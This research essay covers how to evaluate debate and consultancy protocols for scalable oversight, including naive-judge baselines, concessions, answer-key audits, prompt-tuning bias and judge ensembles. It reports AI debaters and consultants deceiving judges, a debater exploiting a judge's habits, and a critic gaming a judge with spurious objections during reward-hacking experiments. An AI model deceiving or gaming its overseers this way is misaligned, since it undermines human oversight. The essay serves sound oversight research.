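A judge can do well on a test because something other than the arguments reveals the answer. The true option may be the more detailed one, or the debater defending the false answer may concede. The answer key may also contain errors, which cause correct verdicts to be marked wrong.

The evaluator should first measure how often a judge picks the true answer from the options alone, then rewrite any distractor that the judge can tell is false without a debate. The rewriting has to come early because new options require new debates. After running those debates, the evaluator can count the concessions and check that both sides had identical prompts. The evaluator should audit the answer key last because the debates help to find its errors.

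### Reading a naive judge's score

Khan and colleagues included a naive judge partly to check whether the judge model's training data included the dataset. With two options and an unfamiliar story, a naive judge should score about 50%. A higher score may come from memory, general knowledge, a clue in the wording or luck.

Luck is easy to underestimate when many people answer few questions. The human naive baseline of 60% came from 480 judgements on only 24 questions. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 points. If everyone gave the same answer to each question, there would effectively be only 24 observations, and the standard error would be 10 points. The evaluator can estimate the actual standard error by averaging the judgements on each question and measuring the spread of those averages. The model judge's 48% came from 47 questions, with a standard error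 of about 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest leak either.

The cost of a leak depends on the protocol. Suppose the options reveal the answer on a share *k* of the questions and the naive judge guesses on the rest:

naive accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

A score of 60% then means that *k* is 20%. If the same were true of the questions in the main human experiment, and judges always got those 20% right, debate's score of 88% would correspond to 85% on the other questions, and consultancy's score of 78% would correspond to 72.5%. The leak would have raised both scores but reduced debate's lead from 12.5 points to 10.

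Michael and colleagues built a similar check into every debate by asking judges for their probabilities before they read any arguments. These initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%, so judges rarely thought they could tell the answer in advance. But the probabilities only measure the judges' confidence, and a judge who always says 52% could still favour the correct answer more often than chance. Evaluators who collect these probabilities should also record how often the favoured answer was correct.

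A stricter baseline hides the question too and shows the judge only the two options. If the judge still beats chance, either the wording reveals the answer or the judge remembers the options. Paraphrasing both options helps distinguish the two explanations, because it disrupts memory of the exact words but can preserve differences in detail or tone. The options-only baseline matters most when the judge can solve the problem unaided. In the school-maths test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the naive judge's average belief in the true answer was 81%, which may simply reflect an ability to do arithmetic.

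Memorization is a particular concern with QuALITY because its science-fiction stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in training. This doesn't matter for a debater, who has the story anyway, but it could matter for a model judge. A naive score near 50% is only partly reassuring, because quotations in a debate may help the judge recall a story it didn't recall from the question alone. Newly written texts avoid the problem.

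### Choosing and rewriting distractors

The choice of wrong answer affects both the naive score and the debates. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues used QuALITY's best distractor. Kenton and colleagues generally picked a wrong option at random. For PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, the wrong answers were altered versions of the correct ones. A random wrong option is usually easier to dismiss than the best distractor, so it probably produces higher naive scores and more concessions. Results from the two designs are therefore hard to compare, even on the same dataset.

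Using only the best distractor makes the test harder but narrower, since the judge never has to reject the other two options. Khan and colleagues also removed questions with options such as "all of the above" from the human trials because those questions made no sense in a two-way debate.

A test with one true option out of two also excludes cases where every proposed answer is wrong. In a post from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako describe coding debates in which each debater wrote its own solution and the judge could reject both. When both solutions failed the tests, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after a debate and 62% accurate after two independent consultancies. Their explanation is that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one must be right. In a two-option test that conclusion is always correct, so the test can't reveal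 the weakness. (Errors in the tests themselves may explain part of the 11%.)

If the options-only baseline reveals a leak, the evaluator can rewrite the distractor to match the true answer in length, detail and tone. The question about Teena is a good model because its two options differ only in what happens on the hike. Someone then has to check the new distractor against the story, since a more specific one may be true.

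If an evaluator instead deletes the questions that the naive judge gets right, the results can overstate a protocol's benefit. A judge who guesses gets about half of the questions right by luck. If its answers are repeatable, it will score 0% on the questions that remain, and a protocol that only restored it to guessing would appear to add 50 points. An evaluator who filters questions this way needs a different judge to measure the baseline afterwards.

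### What the question filters leave out

The rules that Khan and colleagues set for timed and untimed annotators were two of their five filters. They kept a question only if it met all of these conditions:

1. Every untimed annotator chose the correct answer.
2. Fewer than half of the timed annotators chose it.
3. Every untimed annotator agreed that the question was answerable and unambiguous.
4. The untimed annotators gave an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much context the question required.
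5. The answer that the question's writer had marked as correct was also the one that annotators had voted for.

The conditions on untimed agreement and the writer's label keep the answer key accurate, while those on timed annotators and context keep the questions hard. The timed condition probably also removes some leaks, because annotators in a hurry would tend to pick a true option that stood out. But questions that most hurried readers get wrong may have a misleadingly plausible distractor, which would push a naive judge's accuracy below 50%. A naive judge could therefore score 48% even if some questions had leaks, because misleading options on other questions would offset them.

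The filters also limit what the result covers, because they remove questions on which careful readers disagree, and disputes among experts are one of the main reasons for wanting scalable oversight. Judge accuracy on the remaining questions is evidence about problems that have a clear answer but take a long time to check. Some of these questions were still not clear-cut. Khan and colleagues found that in 14% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the correct answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

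Unanimous agreement is a weaker filter when there are fewer validators. Michael and colleagues report that QuALITY's training questions had three untimed validators each and its development questions had five. If a question were so unclear that each validator had a 70% chance of choosing the official answer, it would pass the filter 34% of the time with three validators and 17% of the time with five. Khan and colleagues took their largest test set of 400 questions from the training portion, so it may contain more doubtful questions than a set from the development portion would.

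### Debaters who concede

A concession is an agent's admission that the answer it has to defend is wrong. Suppose the debater on the false side concedes in a share *c* of debates and the judge gets all of those right. If the judge is right in a share *a* of the others,

measured accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

With *a* at 70% and *c* at 20%, measured accuracy is 76%. If the false side always conceded, accuracy would be 100%. Khan and colleagues point out that such a protocol would still be useless when a question has no label and the model doesn't know the answer.

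Khan and colleagues attribute concessions to the human-feedback training that encourages models to be honest. They tried and failed to stop the concessions on general-knowledge and mathematics datasets by changing the prompt, and they suggest that models trained only to be helpful would debate better on these datasets. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a similar problem in a project where people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a function would produce. The researchers abandoned that design mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A debater that argues weakly without conceding can inflate accuracy in the same way, and a search for concessions will miss it.

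Concessions can also distort the comparison between protocols. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge was 76% accurate in debate and, by the earlier estimate, believed about 86% of dishonest consultants. If the false side had conceded in an extra 20% of cases under each protocol, accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points in debate and by 8.6 in consultancy, where the judge made more mistakes that concessions could prevent. Debate's lead would have fallen from 22 points to about 18.

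Small changes to a prompt can affect how often models concede. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, consultants conceded on an extra 3% of the questions. At the rates above, that would add only about one percentage point to consultancy's accuracy, but a series of such edits could add several.

Concessions were also more common with critique-and-refinement, because the critic sometimes demanded changes that the debater defending the false answer could not make. Khan and colleagues reduced concessions by changing the prompts. They repeated the assigned answer when requesting a revision, told the debater not to concede, and let it ignore any criticism that would weaken its case. They also told the critic to help build an argument even when no quotation supported it.

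The evaluator should count each side's concessions and note the round of each. A concession after a strong rebuttal can reasonably be read as a sign that debate is working, since the protocol is meant to make lies hard to defend. But if a debater concedes in its opening argument, before it has seen anything from its opponent, the exchange can't be the reason. A model that intended to deceive the judge would probably not concede at that point.

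Reporting accuracy both with and without the conceded debates shows how much concessions affect it. The figure without them is an imperfect correction because debaters are most likely to concede when the false answer is hard to defend, so the remaining questions are probably harder than average. An evaluator who drops a question from debate also has to drop it from consultancy and the naive baseline.

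### Identical prompts and leaks from the procedure

It might seem sensible to give the debater on the false side extra advice on deception, so that it argues better. Khan and colleagues advise against this for several reasons:

- A model that knows its answer is wrong is more likely to concede.
- Different instructions can produce subtle differences in behaviour that reveal to the judge which side is which.
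- When researchers train copies of one model to convince the judge, the copies should all work from the same prompt.
- In real use nobody may know which answer is false, so nobody could decide which debater should get the advice.

Giving both debaters identical prompts doesn't remove every clue to which side is correct, because the two sides may respond differently. In critique-and-refinement, the debater on the false side was more likely to mention the critique in its revised argument, so a judge could have learned to distrust whichever side mentioned it. Khan and colleagues told the debaters not to write "The critique suggests" and rejected any revision that contained the word "critique".

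The judge's comments can also reveal the answer. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on transcripts of debates between people, in which the human judge had often written something like "I'm leaning towards A" near the end. Human judges were usually right, so the model could have learned to copy their opinion without weighing the arguments. To prevent this, the researchers removed the judge's final question from each transcript before training.

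Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest human debater often took longer to write a speech, which could give the judge a clue. Their software therefore showed the judge the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. It also hid participants' identities until everyone had completed a feedback form, so that a debater's reputation could not influence the judge. With AI debaters, a visible delay or a refusal to answer could also reveal which one is dishonest.

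To test for such leaks, the evaluator can remove the arguments and show a judge everything else, such as response times, formatting and error messages. If the judge can identify the honest side more than half the time, the procedure is leaking information. To find clues within the text, the evaluator can look for words and phrases that one side uses much more often than the other, then read the passages containing them to see whether they are part of a real argument.

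### Errors in the answer key

If a share *e* of the labels in a two-way test are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the judge's mistakes,

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the judge's true accuracy. A judge who is right 80% of the time will score 74% if a tenth of the labels are wrong. Gaps between protocols shrink as well, by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 8.

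In practice the errors may not be random, as Elasky and colleagues found with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. A solution is labeled correct if it passes the tests. Two debaters arguing about a solution can point out where the written specification and the tests conflict. Elasky and colleagues used transcripts of such debates to build a corrected version, BigCodeBench+ (BCB+).

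One task asked for a series whose length matched the number of days in a date range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test expected nine, so it rejected the natural solution, which both debaters had written and the judge had endorsed. Elasky and colleagues changed the specification to match the test. Another task processed three files whose names all became "txt" after the program removed special characters. The test required all three files to have that name, which no real file system allows, so it rejected every correct solution. The researchers changed this test to require three different names. In a third task, every solution crashed because the test file didn't define a constant that the specification required the program to read.

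The audit began with a debate on every original task. A language model then read each transcript alongside the specification, the tests and a reference solution, and listed any flaws. The software closed clear cases if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.85. The other tasks were reviewed individually, and people handled those that remained ambiguous. The automated evaluation found at least one problem in 646 tasks, or 57%.

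| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| The specification has more than one reasonable reading | 552 |
| A test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept trivial or dummy solutions | 243 |
| The specification contradicts itself or misdescribes the input or output | 72 |
| The specification reveals how to write the solution | 6 |

Later review found weaknesses in another 122 tasks, mostly tests that were too easy to pass. In the end, Elasky and colleagues changed the specification or tests of 768 tasks, left 368 unchanged and excluded four that had two reasonable readings leading to opposite verdicts.

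As a check, they compared the results with ten bugs that users had already reported publicly, nine of which the audit had independently identified. They also ran every new test on the reference solution and discarded any test that the solution failed. That prevents some new errors, but a test that accepts the reference solution may still reject a different valid one. Language models did much of the reviewing, and the informal comparison with a stronger model covered only five transcripts. The number of flaws found also depends on the method. An earlier version of the audit, released by Elasky and Nakasako in February 2026, found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous specifications in 208. Even that version's repairs raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points.

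Elasky and colleagues argue that flawed tests hurt debate more than consultancy, because debate rewards a critic for pointing out that valid code will fail a broken test. They use this to explain why judges in the February experiments endorsed 90% of incorrect solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solutions. In their February post, Elasky and Nakasako had instead blamed credulous judges. The two accounts also differ on which benchmark produced the result, since the post reports it on the first version of BCB+ and the later paper attributes it to the uncorrected benchmark.

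If the failed solutions really were wrong, debate misled the judge, but if they were valid and the tests were broken, the judge was right to endorse them. Even a few broken tests can cause a large share of the failures when the models are good at the task. For example, if 8% of tasks have tests that reject valid code and the models solve 90% of the rest, about 17% of solutions will fail, nearly half of them because of broken tests. Someone would have to check the failed solutions directly to settle which explanation is right.

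An audit should therefore examine failures closely, but it should also check cases where the judge agrees with the key. The judge who is 80% accurate scores 74% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. Correcting labels only where the judge appears to be wrong would raise its score to 82%, because the audit would miss the wrong labels that match the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by evaluating every task. With a larger dataset, the evaluator can audit the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

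Even an error-free answer key may measure the wrong thing if it covers only the final answer. In trial debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a solution without checking the claim that the whole argument depended on. Because the final number was right, the approval would still be correct according to the key. The researchers left mathematics out of their main experiments for this reason and suggest grading the reasoning against a rubric instead.

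## Tuning prompts to a fixed set of tasks, and testing on held-out tasks

Designers who find a bias or other flaw may change the protocol, run the same questions again and keep the version with the highest judge accuracy. That version's score is usually due partly to luck on those questions, so it overstates how accurate judges would be on new ones. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of this kind of tuning in tests of embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. For most models, the developers' reported score was above the median across a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but points out that it needn't be deliberate, because a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

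*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a separate test set is needed when choosing a prompt, because otherwise the choice biases the final score. This applies even though choosing a prompt doesn't change the model itself.

### How much the best of twenty versions gains by luck

Suppose a team combines five prompts, two round counts and two word limits, and tests all 20 versions on the same 291 questions. If every version has a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25/291), or 2.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring version should therefore score almost 80% on average, 4.7 points above its true accuracy.

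The errors won't be fully independent, because all the versions face the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all 20 scores but doesn't help one version beat another. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ,

expected excess = *c* × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

where *c* is the average maximum of that many independent draws, or 1.87 for 20 versions. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the excess from 4.7 points to 3.4.

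| Equally good versions tried | 291 questions, independent errors | 291 questions, correlation 0.5 | 47 questions, independent errors | 47 questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 11.8 | 8.3 |

If a team tried 20 versions of debate and only one of consultancy on 47 questions, luck alone could produce a gap about as large as debate's 10-point lead over consultancy in the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues. Trying the same number of versions of each would remove much of the inflation in the gap, but both scores would still be too high.

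In practice, some versions are better than others. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors on 291 questions are independent. The highest-scoring of 20 versions will beat the average by about 6 points, of which 2.3 are real and 3.7 are luck. The tuning has improved the protocol, but its score will probably fall by 3.7 points on new questions.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of calculation on systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the version that scores best. It chose prompts using 8 to 256 questions and measured their real improvement on 600 others. The gap between the apparent and real improvement was about as large as the calculation predicted from the noise in the scores.

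### How Khan and colleagues separated tuning from testing

Before their main human experiment, Khan and colleagues spent five weeks refining the set-up in seven smaller trials.

| Trial | Questions | Judgements | Main purpose or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 567 | First run with people |
| 2 | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of four drafts |
| 3 | 16 | 170 | A prompt that encouraged more conflict |
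| 4 | 16 | 336 | Critique-and-refinement, in debates only |
| 5 | 32 | 578 | Short and long arguments |
| 6 | 16 | 318 | Equal word allowances for debate and consultancy |
| 7 | 16 | 241 | Judges who could ask questions |
| Main experiment | 47 | 953 | Best of sixteen drafts, chosen by GPT-4-Turbo |

Every trial used new questions from stories the judges had not seen, because they would have remembered the old ones. As a result, a version could not score well in the main experiment just because it had been lucky with the trial questions. In debates where the judge couldn't ask questions, accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments. It was 88% in the main experiment, so reporting the best trial instead would have raised the reported accuracy by about four points.

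The trials were less useful for finding the best version. If all the judges tended to answer each question the same way, the standard error could be as high as 8 points with 16 questions and an accuracy of 88%. Differences in question difficulty could therefore explain the whole range from 86% to 92%. Several settings also changed at once between trials.

Model judges retain nothing from earlier experiments, so Khan and colleagues could reuse questions with them. They compared prompts and ranked debaters on 291 questions, then measured judge accuracy on 400 others. A prompt that had done well on the 291 questions by chance had no advantage on the 400. Every model judge they tried was more accurate with debate than with consultancy on the 400 questions.

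The debaters were tuned for win rate instead of judge accuracy. Win rate is how often the judge picks a debater's answer when that debater argues for each side in turn, so it can be calculated without an answer key. Tuning for accuracy would have favoured the tips on deception that made the debater on the false side more likely to concede, whereas tuning for win rate penalises those tips because a debater who concedes loses.

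Khan and colleagues also chose their human judges without using the answer key. They trained 30 people on easier questions about magazine articles, then kept 21 based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. Agreement ranked the judges in almost the same order as accuracy did. The 88% therefore describes a selected group of good judges.

Khan and colleagues tuned both debate and consultancy for win rate. Their judges became more accurate with stronger debaters but less accurate with stronger consultants, so the same kind of tuning can widen debate's lead. The effect is real and not due to chance in which questions were used, but its size depends on how much tuning the designers did.

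### Why new questions are not new tasks

These trials used only questions from QuALITY, with similar stories, the same filters, two answer options and a tool for checking quotations. Testing a prompt on new questions from the same dataset can reveal that it did well on the old ones by chance, but not that it works only on this kind of task. For example, Khan and colleagues told debaters to list quotations they might use, which helps with any QuALITY story but not with a maths problem.

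Suppose debate's benefit varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 8 points. If an evaluator tests only one kind, their estimate of the average benefit across all kinds has a standard error of at least 8 points, however many questions they use. Testing nine randomly chosen kinds would reduce the part of the error that comes from the choice of task to 8/√9, or about 2.7 points. After a few hundred questions, adding a second dataset is usually more informative than adding more questions from the first.

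Prompts can also overfit to one model. Khan and colleagues first tuned their prompts with Claude 2, but some of the improvements disappeared when they switched to GPT-4-Turbo. Telling debaters how the judge would score them helped Claude 2.1 slightly but did not help GPT-4-Turbo. They eventually tuned on both models at once.

Choosing a dataset can also be a form of selection. In earlier work, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten benchmarks, with no text hidden from the judge. Debate beat the simpler methods only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged debate, because on each benchmark they compared it with the best of several ways of prompting a single model. They report debate's failures on the other benchmarks and explain why they chose QuALITY, so readers can see that the positive result came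 from a task chosen partly because it suited debate.

### Nine tasks in place of one

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests in 2024, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments in all the main experiments. The standard debates lasted three rounds, and for each argument the model wrote four drafts and chose the most persuasive.

| Type of task | Datasets |
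|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA, very difficult science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text |
| No hidden text | MMLU; TruthfulQA; PrOntoQA; GSM8K; GPQA without the explanation |
| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures |

The six protocols were debate, random consultancy, open versions of both, and two baselines in which the judge answered directly, with and without the hidden text. The study used about five million calls to language models.

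Debate beat random consultancy on every task. For the images task, however, the paper's main text describes the difference as statistically significant and its appendix says that it wasn't. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results for debate were much less consistent:

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
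| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No clear difference (*p* = 0.11) |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally accurate. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest, though all four did better when they could read the text themselves than they did with debate. On tasks with no hidden text, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and that result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

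The results with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge are a poor test of oversight when no text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters were copies of the same model and so no stronger than the judge. This includes all the results on the images task, because none of the other judges could process images. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges and conclude that without a hidden text, debate had little or no benefit over having the judge answer directly. They suspect that judges would do better with training, because language models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

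An analysis of 24 mistakes by the strongest judge points to another reason. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 mistakes were errors in the judge's own logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's case. On TruthfulQA, half of the 12 mistakes involved an ambiguous question. Better quotations might have prevented many of the mistakes people made in the QuALITY debates, but they can't help a judge who fails to follow a valid argument.

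Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of varying ability write opening arguments against one another. On the hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. On the tasks without a hidden text, the debaters differed much less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy varied much less between them.

They also varied the settings that designers commonly tune. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did using one draft instead of four or letting the debaters take turns. Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered accuracy. If settings like these matter so little, different versions of a protocol will often be about equally good, and most of the top-scoring version's lead will be luck.

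One of the tuned improvements in the QuALITY experiments did not carry over to a second study. Khan and colleagues tried different numbers of example debates in the judge's prompt and reported a gain of six points for GPT-4-Turbo with two to four examples. Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement with six examples. Part of the original gain may have come from choosing the number of examples that scored best, but the two studies also used different judges, tasks and examples.

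The two studies are not fully independent. Kenton and colleagues drew their QuALITY questions from the same 400 that Khan and colleagues had used and adapted the same prompts, so their QuALITY result repeats the earlier finding with new models but not new questions. The other eight tasks are a better test of whether those prompts work elsewhere. But these tasks may not all have been held out while Kenton and colleagues designed their own study, since they recommend BoolQ for trying out protocols quickly and mention their experience with it.

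### Newer models and tasks

Experiments from 2026 on debates without a hidden text again gave mixed results. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Human and model judges gave an answer before and after reading the debate.

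People's accuracy rose significantly (in the statistical sense) after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because guessing again would be expected to bring people from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, respectively. With groups of those sizes, 57.6% is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, and the final gap of 8.9 points between debate and consultancy has a standard error of 7.6 points.

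The results for model judges depended heavily on the model. Carro and colleagues first tested eight models, before giving some judges deliberately true or false beliefs about the topics. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The changes for the other six were not significant. Researchers who tested only one of these judges could have concluded that debate helps, has no effect or does serious harm.

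Carro and colleagues also summarise the coding experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That could explain some of the variation between tasks and judges. Evaluators should therefore measure how well the agents classify answers before attributing the results to the protocol.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters instead of only prompting them. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge, and compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution. The highest accuracy on a held-out half of the problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%,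 so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

That test used new questions from the same task, because both halves were random samples of one dataset. The highest accuracy during training is also the best of many measurements, so some luck may still inflate both figures. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate and fell without it. This finding doesn't depend on picking the best moment to stop training, which nobody could identify without an answer key.

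Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to Wells and colleagues' easier mathematics dataset, which the model could mostly solve before training, though the models and training methods differed too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also needed word limits to stop their critic from winning almost every exchange by writing more. The benefits of debate training may therefore depend on choices like these, and testing on a held-out half of the same dataset can't show whether they do.

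### Safeguards, their costs and their weaknesses

Designers can limit the effects of tuning in several ways, some already common in oversight research and others mainly proposals from other fields.

| Safeguard | Cost | Weakness | Use in oversight studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Fewer questions for tuning and for the final test | Can't reveal that a protocol suits only one kind of task | Used |
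| Held-out task families | New prompts, tools and answer keys for each family | A few families give an uncertain average | Approximated by testing many tasks |
| Hidden test set with limited submissions | An outside organiser has to run the tests | Every published score reveals something about the questions | Proposed |
| Fixed analysis plan | Less freedom to correct a bad decision | A plan can be vague or specify a poor test | Partly used |
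| Reporting every variant | More runs and a longer report | Readers can't tell whether anything is missing | Used for some settings |

Held-out questions prevent inflated scores only if designers don't repeatedly test on them. Assuming 75% accuracy, splitting 400 questions in half raises the standard error of the final score from 2.2 points to 3.1. If the designers then test five equally good versions on the held-out half and report the best, its score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, assuming the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5. In that case, the split removes little of the inflation.

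**Held-out task families** are groups of tasks, such as reading, logic and programming, that differ in what the judge needs to check. Designers would tune a protocol on one or two families, freeze it and test it on another. The nine-task study came close for the prompts developed on QuALITY, but it compared all the tasks together instead of reserving a family for the end. A poor result on a new family can be hard to interpret, because the judge may be too weak for the task under any protocol.

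With a **hidden test set**, an organiser keeps the questions and answers private and runs each team's protocol on them. This is harder for oversight than for ordinary benchmarks, because the organiser has to run the judge and agents as well as compare answers with a key. Limiting submissions still matters, because a team that sees 20 scores can pick the luckiest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the "ladder" that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. The ladder gives a team a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so the team gets no credit for small, lucky gains.

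An organiser can correct the winning score instead of restricting submissions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares raw and adjusted winning scores on simulated leaderboards. In an oversight study, the adjustment would require results from every version the team tried, including those it abandoned early.

A **fixed analysis plan** states the main comparison, the judge, the sample size and the rules for excluding data, such as whether to drop debates in which someone concedes, before anyone sees the results. Carro and colleagues did part of this by calculating the number of participants in advance and correcting for multiple tests. But they calculated that number to detect whether the effect of a protocol depended on people's prior beliefs, while their headline result compares accuracy before and after a debate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* is a fuller example from outside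 oversight research. It began with an exploratory study, then ran a second study with a plan registered in advance.

**Reporting every variant** is the easiest safeguard for finished work. The number of versions tried, the median score and the best score together show how much the result depends on selection. Even two prompts can be informative. For example, the gain reported by Elasky and colleagues roughly halved with a simpler prompt. The median can be too pessimistic if it includes early drafts that nobody would use, so designers should say which versions they consider serious candidates, preferably before testing them.

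A team with 400 questions could tune on half of them, write down its main comparison, and then run the frozen protocol once on the other half. If the team can add another dataset, one from a different family will be more useful than extra questions of the same kind.

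## Arguments optimised for one judge, held-out judges and judge ensembles

Testing on held-out questions and tasks can't show whether a result depends on one judge. Designers often select or train arguments to win a judge's approval, and an argument can do that by offering better evidence or by suiting the judge's habits. The debater in Radhakrishnan's early runs learned to exploit one such habit by saying that the correct answer might seem right "at first glance".

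*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that when a system optimises its answers for an automatic scorer, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. The outcome is harder to predict in debate, because both sides optimise. Accuracy falls if a trick helps the false side more, rises if it helps the true side more, and stays the same if it helps both equally.

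### Best-of-N selection, step by step

Best-of-N is the simplest way to optimise an argument. A model writes N drafts, and a selector keeps the one it finds most persuasive. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, N was 16:

1. The debater reads the story and the debate so far, then writes sixteen drafts of its next argument, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. The selector, a model that can't see the story, reads each draft and estimates the probability that it would choose the debater's answer.
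3. The draft with the highest probability goes into the transcript, and the other fifteen are discarded.
4. The opponent goes through the same steps for the other answer.
5. Both debaters read the two chosen arguments and start the next round.

A three-round debate takes 96 drafts, 16 for each of the six arguments the judge sees. Selecting the six doesn't require an answer key. GPT-4-Turbo was both the selector and the model judge, so the same model had already chosen each argument over fifteen others before judging the debate.

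A simple model shows how much of this appeal might carry over to another judge. Suppose the drafts vary in how well they would persuade any judge and, independently, in how well they suit this judge's habits. If each quality has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of sixteen drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it raises the total by 2.5. Half of that increase is general appeal, so a judge with different habits would see a gain of only 1.25.

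### Why optimisation helped debate and hurt consultancy

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models by varying N and the amount of critique-and-refinement. They rated the debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. Higher-rated debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but their advantage was larger when they defended the true answer.

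In consultancy, optimisation lowered the judge's accuracy because it helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so searching through drafts mostly helps them find better ways to deceive.

For example, if optimisation raises how often the judge believes correct consultants from 90% to 94% and incorrect ones from 70% to 86%, the judge's accuracy falls from 60% to 54%. Some decline is unavoidable once a consultant becomes persuasive enough, because a judge who believes nearly every consultant can't score far above 50%, a limit that doesn't apply to debate.

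The benefit in debate is less clear with human judges. The first human trial used no best-of-N selection or critique, yet judges were roughly as accurate as in the main experiment. The two experiments used different questions and models, so comparing them doesn't establish whether there is a benefit. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also describe the link between skill and accuracy as ambiguous for the strongest debaters in that study.

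### When the selector and the judge differ

Khan and colleagues repeated the optimisation with GPT-4-Base selecting the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo still judging. The judge was less accurate than when GPT-4-Turbo did both, and its accuracy rose less as the debaters became stronger. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences, and used the same model for both roles in their main experiments to get the highest accuracy.

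The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a mismatch, because GPT-4-Base always predicted answer A. A selector with such a strong position bias may be poor at telling good drafts from bad ones, whichever judge is used. Khan and colleagues also assumed that each debater's rating stayed the same when the selector changed.

They also kept the same debates and replaced the judge. With Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judging, some of the 20 debaters changed places in the ranking, but accuracy still rose with debater strength. This is better evidence that the gain doesn't depend entirely on how GPT-4-Turbo judges.

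People seem to differ more from the models. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 that the model judges rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 that they rated −60. By those ratings, Claude should win about 69% of debates between the two, but people were about equally accurate with either. They were more accurate with the GPT-4 debaters, although the best GPT-4-Turbo debater, rated 141, was only 62 points above Claude. A rating from model judges is therefore a rough guide to how an argument will affect people.

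### Debaters trained by self-play

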